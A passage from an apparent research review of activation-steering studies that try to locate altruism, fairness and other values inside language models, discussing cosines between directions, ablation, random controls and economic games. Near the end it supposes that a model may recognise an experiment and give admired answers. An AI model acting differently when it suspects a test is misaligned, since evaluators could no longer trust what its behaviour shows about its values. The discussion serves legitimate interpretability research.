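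Sun and Zhang started from a written description of altruism as benefiting other people, often at some personal sacrifice or risk, without expecting anything back. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. They then collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions that favoured altruism and five that favoured self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They recorded the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged them over each whole answer, and took the usual difference between the two sets. They steered the model at layer 20 of 28.

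In the dictator game, Qwen gave an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 with a steering strength of 3. Positive steering also raised its offers in the ultimatum game, made it cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, and made it pay more in an "apology" game, where it had caused the other player to lose $100. Moving from written dilemmas to games changes the task more than moving between money games. At higher strengths the answers became less coherent; some included reasons that didn't match the choice, and some switched between English and Chinese.

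Steering also changed how the model explained itself. At a strength of 3, the word "kind" appeared about once per answer in the dictator game, compared with once in fifty answers without steering. But the model's writing and its choices didn't always change to the same degree. In the apology game, increasing the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only 50%.

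The gap was wider for a second direction, which Sun and Zhang built in the same way for forgiveness. Steering along it raised GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of forgiveness in every game, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in several of them. In a trust game with a partner who had previously returned nothing, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously and tended to send around $30, whereas the unsteered model was more sympathetic and more willing to invest. Scoring only the explanations would have made the steering look successful. The dollar amounts are better evidence than GPT-4.1 mini's ratings, which are not a fully independent check because it had also helped select the answers used to build the direction.

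The researchers also asked whether a model represents its own altruism separately from the altruism it expects of others. They built another direction from optimistic and pessimistic statements about how other people behave, and rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what the other player would give. Steering along this direction changed the model's predictions more than steering along the original altruism direction did. The two directions therefore overlap but are at least partly distinct.

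Zhang and colleagues report that steering increased investment in the trust game. They told the investor in the prompt that the other player might return some of the money, so steering may have raised the model's estimate of how much it would get back rather than its regard for the other player.

### Whether altruism and selfishness lie on one line

If altruism and selfishness are opposite ends of one line, steering a model backwards along its altruism direction should make it more selfish. Llama's gifts and investments both fell, as this predicts. Qwen became slightly more selfish down to a steering strength of −2, but beyond that its dictator and ultimatum offers rose. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction. They add that Runjin Chen and colleagues also found it easier to steer toward a trait than away from it.

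Part of the asymmetry could come from Qwen's low starting point, since a model that gives $15 can give at most $15 less but up to $85 more. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's trust investment started almost as low, at 16.4%, and negative steering still reduced it to 2.8%. A low starting point also can't explain why Qwen's offers rose. They rose at steering strengths that were beginning to make its answers less coherent, so the rise may reflect a general breakdown and have little to do with altruism.

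The two models also differ without steering. In the neutral condition of the dictator game, Llama gave 46.4%, close to the 49.1% it gave under the generous prompt and far from the 22.1% it gave under the selfish one. Qwen's activations without any instruction resembled those under the self-interested instructions. Subtracting one condition's activations from the other's always produces a line between them, but the model's ordinary state may lie near either end or off the line. Both studies could therefore be right about the models they tested.

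A more direct test would be to build two directions, one from neutral to generous and one from neutral to selfish, and measure the angle between them. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It should be close to −1 if altruism and selfishness lie on one line with the neutral state between them, and closer to 0 if they are separate traits.

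### A steering study with no dose effect

In a convincing steering experiment, a stronger push has a larger effect, at least until the model breaks down. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, steered the same Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used, and found no such pattern. The prompts gave the dictator an age and a gender, described the choice as giving or taking, and mentioned whether the two players would meet afterwards. Ma built a direction for each of these variables and removed the part it shared with the others. For two directions, the formula is

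**v**₁ − ((**v**₁ · **v**₂) / |**v**₂|²) **v**₂

Researchers could use the same step to remove a direction for compliance from a direction for generosity, then test whether what remains still affects giving.

Ma then tried to change how much a female persona affected giving. Ma added only the part of the gender direction that pointed the same way as the difference between answering $10 and answering $0. Ma tested 61 strengths at each of 31 layers, running 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. The persona's effect on whether the model gave anything was statistically significant in 320 combinations, and positive in 315 of those.

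Ma takes this as evidence that the interventions often influenced the model's decisions, but acknowledges that the effects followed no clear pattern. The strength of the push was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (correlation below 0.05), and the significant effects were mostly positive even when the push was away from "female".

The results look much like what would happen if steering had no effect. In the unsteered experiment, the female persona's coefficient was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. The true coefficient is uncertain, but if it were 0.211, repeating the unsteered experiment would give a significant result about a fifth of the time, and that result would almost always be positive. With steering, Ma found significant results 17% of the time.

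The study also shows why the angle between two directions can't replace a behavioural test. In most layers, the gender direction pointed partly the same way as the decision direction, with cosines between about 0.25 and 0.75, but the persona had very little effect on how much the model gave.

### Other models and a larger one

Cook and colleagues steered four open models with 13 to 27 billion parameters. They built their direction from pairs of prompts for the version of the dictator game disguised as currency trading. One prompt in each pair described a "rationally optimizing agent", and the other a "fair and equitable agent". Although the prompts were about trading, the direction also moved offers in the plain dictator game considerably, toward zero or toward half. Even Gemma 3, which gave nothing without steering, moved toward equal offers when the researchers steered it strongly enough.

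This is useful evidence of transfer, since the disguised game looks so different from the plain one. But the researchers chose their prompts to capture fairness, and a direction built from "generous" and "selfish" had much the same effect in the dictator game. A move toward giving half therefore doesn't show whether a direction represents fairness or generosity. Cook and colleagues also found that steering worked less well in a job-search task with a series of decisions.

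The largest model that anyone steered in these studies is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on which Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used two methods. One was to increase the activity of features that a sparse autoencoder had already identified and another model had labelled. The other was to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's choice from its activations:

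score = **w** · **h** + *b*

The weights **w** then serve as the steering direction.

Their clearest results concern risk. The model chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a larger prize or nothing. Unsteered, it began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Increasing two risk-related features moderately lowered that point to about 75, and increasing them more strongly lowered it to between 65 and 70. The effect of prompting was harder to control. Telling the model to be "barely risky" had no effect, but "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes as low as 20 to 25 tokens. Steering can evidently produce graded changes in an economic preference in a model almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

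The altruism part of the study is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues had the model play the responder in an ultimatum game and trained the probe by labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected offers "low altruism". But a selfish responder also accepts any offer above zero. Offers also varied in size, and responders tend to accept larger ones, so the probe may have learned to recognise a good offer.

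In the other method, Fan and colleagues increased the activity of one feature labelled as altruism. This feature was not among the ten most active when the model played the game without steering, but it became the most active after steering. Steering can therefore change a model's choice by adding something that previously had little influence on it.

### How much directions for different values overlap

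Once researchers have directions for several values, they can check whether those directions are distinct by measuring the cosine between them. In a space with about four thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a modest overlap is unlikely to be chance. But the overlap may reflect how the researchers built the directions.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) built directions in OLMo-2 1B, a very small open model, for six moral foundations, the broad areas of moral concern that one psychological theory proposes. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six matched directions unrelated to morality. The model therefore seems to represent something that the moral concepts share.

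The researchers also built non-moral directions that all used the same pool of neutral texts for comparison. Those had an average cosine of 0.53, twice the figure for the moral ones, because subtracting the same texts makes directions more similar. If **a**, **b** and **n** are perpendicular and equally long, **a** − **n** and **b** − **n** have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −**n**. Two unrelated values can therefore look closely related just because a researcher subtracted the same neutral prompts from both. Measuring the angle between generosity and selfishness therefore requires separate neutral prompts for each.

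*VIAS* (2026), which studies how to steer models toward an organisation's values, reports even more overlap. It built directions for 21 values in three models, and the average cosines between them were 0.91 to 0.94. Each direction was also close to a general direction from violating values to complying with them. *VIAS* notes that this overlap is consistent with how it constructed the pairs of texts. The directions may have failed to separate the values, so the overlap doesn't show that these models have a single value.

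These two studies compare different values, so they test whether the values are distinct. To test agreement, a researcher would build several directions for the same value, each from a different task. For altruism, one could come from the dictator game, another from the public goods game and a third from an agent deciding whether to use its limited steps on someone else's problem. The researcher could also build compliance and fairness directions from the same tasks, then put the cosines between all the directions in a matrix like Campbell and Fiske's. If the model holds one unified altruism value, the altruism directions should be closer to one another than to the compliance or fairness directions, and each should change behaviour in the tasks used to build the others.

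## Judging what a shared direction proves

If steering a model along one direction makes it give more in several games, it is tempting to conclude that the direction is the model's altruism. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Steering along the direction changes the model's choices in several tasks.
2. The direction represents altruism, and not something else that raises giving.
3. The model uses the direction when nobody steers it.
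4. A representation that a model uses in this way amounts to a value.

The published experiments mostly test whether steering changes a model's behavior on several tasks. Those results could all be correct even if the model had no altruistic value.

### How reliably steering carries over

Zhang and colleagues' direction changed Llama's choices in every game they tried, and directions for other traits have also carried over between tasks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction built from maths problems alone changed how much confidence small models expressed on three other sets of questions.

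But steering doesn't always work. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to steer three open models toward each of 67 behaviours, such as being concise or taking initiative. They got a reliable effect for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. Braun (2026) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a direction that works on average may still do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Zhang and colleagues used one wording for each new game, apart from changing the multiplier in the dictator game, so it is unclear how often a rewording would weaken or reverse the effect.

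Some tasks are also harder to steer than others. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted hints at wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, then steered three models to mention the hints in their reasoning. Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. In that model, a direction built from one kind of hint worked about as well on other kinds, but the effect depended heavily on the questions, with mentions rising by 26 percentage points on one set and only 6 on another. If steering toward generosity failed in a new task, the task might be hard to steer, even if altruism normally plays a part in it.

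Transfer between games is weaker evidence of a common value than it seems, because steering one behaviour often changes others. In Ong and colleagues' models, 33% to 50% of pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, while random directions changed almost nothing. In the smallest model, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours. When side effects are this common, a direction could easily affect four money games with similar prompts without representing a general value.

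### What the direction represents

The ultimatum game result is the hardest to explain as altruism. Steering Llama toward generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder, whereas an altruist would accept any offer. Suppose steering raises a responder's minimum from $20 to $40, and the proposer offers $30 of $100. The steered responder rejects the offer, so it loses $30 and the proposer loses $70. Someone enforcing fairness might do that, but it doesn't fit well with generosity.

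Zhang and colleagues describe positive steering as moving behaviour in a "generous or fairness-oriented direction". That description covers both higher offers and higher demands, although a higher offer gives the other player more money and a higher demand risks leaving them with none.

The altruistic interpretation has two possible defenses. An altruist might reject a low offer in order to teach the proposer to treat the next person better, but the prompt mentions no next person. The model may also have confused the two roles. The dictator prompt asks for the amount "given to the other player", and the responder prompt asks for the minimum amount "given to you", so steering may raise whatever amount someone is given. In that case, the direction would depend more on the phrasing than on anyone's welfare.

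Steering also raised gifts in the dictator game where each dollar given delivers only 25 cents. Under the linear formula, giving at that price requires *w* to be above 4. More flexible formulas allow small gifts at this price, so this is weaker evidence than the responder's demands. If steering pushes the model toward choosing half, that would explain both results and the rise in the trust investment to 43.2%. The puzzles that Zhang and colleagues used as a check don't rule out a habit of halving sums of money.

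Another doubt arises because the direction came from prompts that assigned the model a character, either "generous" or "selfish". Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes whatever the prompts share, including the fact that there is a character to play, but leaves the difference between the characters. Adding the result to a neutral prompt may therefore work much like adding the word "generous" to it. A model that follows instructions would then give more in every game, just as it does with an explicit persona.

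Similar methods can produce a direction for almost any role. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had models answer questions while playing roles such as a robot, then averaged the activations over answers that fitted the role. The resulting robot direction doesn't show that the model is fundamentally a robot. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI character, makes the related point that researchers construct a persona vector from a contrast they choose.

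A researcher could avoid persona words by using only neutral prompts. They could collect hundreds of differently worded dictator games, separate those in which the model gave a lot from those in which it gave little, and subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. The resulting direction might still represent fairness or a response to wording, but it couldn't represent an instruction to play someone generous.

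### Whether the model uses the direction unsteered

Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to change a model's choice, but not that the model normally uses that direction to choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that steering may bypass the earlier computation that normally produces the feature. Fan and colleagues' altruism feature, which became prominent only under steering, may be an example of this.

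Zhang and colleagues' patching experiment is closer to ordinary use because it swaps in activity that the model produced itself. It shows that much of the effect of the words "generous" and "selfish" passes through the features they found. But the neutral prompt contains neither word, and they didn't remove the features while the model answered it, so the 46.4% that Llama gives without a persona might depend on something else.

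Llama's unsteered choices give some reason to doubt that it holds one unified value. It gave nearly half in the dictator game but invested little in the trust game, where giving is cheaper. But the trust game also involves risk and beliefs about what the banker will return, so a cautious player might send little despite caring about the banker. This could explain the gap for a player with mixed motives, though not for a linear altruist.

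A researcher could help settle this by measuring how far the unsteered activations lie along the generosity direction in each game, just before the model answers. If they lie equally far along it in both games, something else, such as caution, is probably reducing the investment. If they lie much further along it in the dictator game, the model may be treating the trust game as an investment in which generosity hardly matters.

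Anthropic researchers ran this kind of test on emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and built a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and ranked the activities by how strongly the model preferred them. Without steering, activities tended to rank higher if reading about them produced stronger activation along the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71), and lower if it produced stronger activation along the "hostile" direction (−0.74).

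Next, they steered the model along 35 of these directions. Steering toward "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it. Across the 35 emotions, the correlations measured without steering predicted the steering effects with a correlation of 0.85. If steering had only added an artificial influence, there would have been little reason for the two to match. But the 35 emotions may differ mainly in how pleasant they are, in which case the match is closer to one finding than to 35.

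No one seems to have done the same for altruism. Sun and Zhang did find that activations lay further along their altruism direction in games where altruistic instructions produced more altruistic answers. But they averaged the activations over the whole answer, including the model's explanation, so a kind-sounding explanation could have raised the measurement regardless of what produced the choice.

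### Why steering can be strong when correlations are weak

The human studies and the steering results can both hold, despite seeming to conflict, because they measure different quantities. The human studies measure how closely generosity in games tracks generosity in the field across people, and the correlation is only about 0.14. The steering results measure the effect of steering a model along one direction, which can change its giving in every game.

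Suppose that giving in any task is the sum of two independent parts:

giving = shared part + task-specific part

The shared part is the same in every task and has a variance of 1 across individuals. The task-specific part differs in each task and has a variance of 6. Giving in each task then has a variance of 7. Two tasks have only the shared part in common, so they correlate at 1/7, or about 0.14.

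Suppose someone raises every individual's shared part by 5. Giving then rises by 5 in every task, almost twice its standard deviation of √7, or about 2.65. The correlation between tasks stays at 0.14 because everyone's giving rises by the same amount.

Human studies measure how much of the existing variation comes from the shared part, while steering measures what happens when a researcher changes that part. For example, all the plants in a greenhouse might get about the same light, so light would explain little of the difference in their heights, even though covering the roof would stunt them all.

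The example also shows why the size of the push matters. The shared part has a standard deviation of 1, so raising it by 5 takes it far outside the normal range across individuals. A more natural change of 1 would raise giving by about 0.4 standard deviations in each task. Steering studies would be easier to interpret if researchers reported the size of the push relative to how much a model's activations vary along the direction across ordinary prompts.

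Even a real shared cause may predict a particular choice poorly. In this example, knowing an individual's shared part exactly would explain only one-seventh of the variance in any one task. A large steering effect in four games therefore does not predict how generously an unsteered model will behave in a fifth.

### When a representation amounts to a value

A model can represent generosity without being generous, since it has to represent generosity to follow a story about a miser who gives away a fortune. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions are active for whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and don't by themselves track any one character's emotions, including the assistant's. If generosity works the same way, its direction could be active because the user is generous or because the conversation is about charity.

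To count as the model's value, the representation should be active when the model weighs its own loss against someone else's gain. It should also respond to both amounts, so that the model gives more readily when it loses less or the other player gains more. If a representation did this across many tasks and guided the model's choices, it would be hard to say what else the model would need to count as altruistic, since altruism as defined here doesn't require feeling.

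Even when tasks share a direction, it may be unclear whether the value belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. One word in the prompt cut Llama's average gift to 22.1%, so its generosity depends partly on that character. *This Is So Claude!* describes a proposal by Beckmann and Butlin (2026) that the candidate for a mind might be a persona rather than the whole model. The proposal requires personas to correspond to distinct, stable regions of activation space, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary. A value that disappears when the persona changes might belong to the usual assistant character rather than to the model in general. Knowing that character's values may still be enough to predict what the assistant will do.

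### Removing the direction

If unsteered giving depends on a direction, removing the direction should reduce giving. The simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**

where **u** is the direction scaled to length 1. For *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers removed a direction that tracks whether a statement is true. This changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%.

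Removing a direction from a network's activations does not necessarily remove the information it encodes. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information from small networks' activations, removed the direction each classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. The new classifiers did as well as the old ones. Jiang illustrates the problem with a network that stores the same fact in two places. Deleting one copy may ruin the network's performance or leave it unchanged, depending on which copy the network uses, but the other copy remains either way.

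Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear classifier can recover the information, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, but less than 3% with random directions. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, so some could remain in another form.

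Other researchers have found the same redundancy in individual features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed fifteen features that helped a model choose the right name, and the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. *Many Are My Names* (2026) avoided removing features because it found that deleting one rarely changed a behaviour known to be linked to it. So if Llama kept giving half after someone deleted the generosity direction, that would be only weak evidence that it doesn't use generosity.

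The full test for altruism would be to remove everything that distinguishes generous from selfish activations, then run the neutral games. Giving should fall in every game, and by more than it does after random removals. The model should still be able to explain the rules, because it might also give less if it no longer understood the game.

### Comparing and matching directions

If a model has one altruistic value, directions built from different games should agree, but the cosine between them can be a misleading measure of agreement. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that part of a direction may have no effect on the output, so very different directions can have the same effect. Suppose two directions contain the same useful part, and each also contains a different inert part *k* times as long. If all these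 parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the directions is

1 / (1 + *k*²)

With *k* = 2, that is 0.2, although the two directions do exactly the same thing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering directions for several traits, in models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For sentiment, two directions built by different methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet steering along either produced similar text. This would be more convincing if they had also reported how much each direction changed the text, because two directions that do very little will also produce similar results. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that directions with similar effects don't always have similar angles. One of their directions worked on other sets of questions without pointing the same way as the directions built from those questions. It is therefore better to compare directions by testing whether each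 one works on the task the other was built from.

A low cosine between generosity and compliance, a rival explanation, would also not show that the two are separate. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the side effects of steering. Some effects even reversed depending on which trait was steered. Steering one model to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough.

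A better approach is to build a direction for each rival and see which pattern of choices the supposed altruism direction produces. The table shows what steering toward each direction should do.

| Steering toward | Responder's smallest acceptable offer | Choice between $60 each, and $50 for itself with $200 for the other | Tasks that affect nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Falls | More often the unequal option | Little change |
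| Fairness | Rises | More often $60 each | Little change |
| Compliance | Depends on what the prompt seems to want | Depends on what the prompt seems to want | Follows more hints about trivial matters |
| Positive tone | No clear change | No clear change | More cheerful wording |

A direction can be fairly specific and still have some side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering toward "nervous" raised a model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The two traits are correlated, so some spillover makes sense. Similarly, an altruism direction could modestly affect politeness and still be mostly about altruism.

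Psychological theory can help predict which side effects are reasonable. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built directions for 20 human values that Schwartz's theory arranges in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Some of their methods averaged differences in the model's activations, while others adjusted a direction until it produced the desired answers. Both kinds steered about equally well. In one base model, the similarities between directions correlated with the theory at 0.51 for the best averaging method, but at 0.12 or less for the methods that adjusted directions to produce the answers. A direction can therefore change behaviour as intended without relating to other values as the theory predicts.

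The best method used sparse autoencoder features, as Zhang and colleagues did, which is mildly encouraging for their approach. But the method's correlation fell to 0.33 in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also was.

### Random controls and realistic work

Random controls would show whether an arbitrary push of the same size also raises giving. Zhang and colleagues used randomly chosen features as a control for patching, but not for steering in the other games. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses two controls that would be easy to copy: a random direction, and a direction built from the same pairs of texts with the labels randomly swapped within each pair, which removes the contrast. The real directions had effects three to ten times as large as the controls. The controls were still worth running, because random pushes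 often made the model less sycophantic instead of leaving it unchanged.

The most useful test of generality would be to steer an agent doing ordinary work and see whether it spends more steps fixing errors that hurt someone else, but no more steps on errors that affect nobody. Researchers would also have to check that the agent is still competent, because an agent confused by steering may leave its own job unfinished, and they could mistake this for sacrificing its work to help others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of changing behaviour in two models and found that no steering method beat a carefully written prompt without causing more side effects. When the prompts were in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

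### What internal evidence can add

Some competing explanations predict the same choices in every test a researcher can set. A model might share with another player because it cares about that player's gain, or because it recognises an experiment and gives the answer that people admire. Disguising the games helps, but a capable model may still recognise the experiment, and its answers alone won't reveal whether it has. A researcher with access to the activations could look for a representation of being in a test, remove it, and see whether the model still shares.

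Internal evidence can also separate the motives behind a single choice. In the trust game, for example, an investment could reflect regard for the banker or hope of a return. Sun and Zhang's separate directions for a model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects of others suggest a way to distinguish these motives. If removing the direction for expected altruism lowers the investment but removing the direction for the model's own altruism does not, the motive was probably hope of a return.

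Researchers still rely on behaviour to interpret these tests. They call a direction "generosity" because of the prompts they built it from and the choices it changes, and Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that output alone can never identify one direction as the real representation. But researchers can find out whether a model's giving depends on recognising a test without identifying a unique direction. If removing that recognition made the model keep all its money, a perfect record of sharing in games would be very little evidence about its values.
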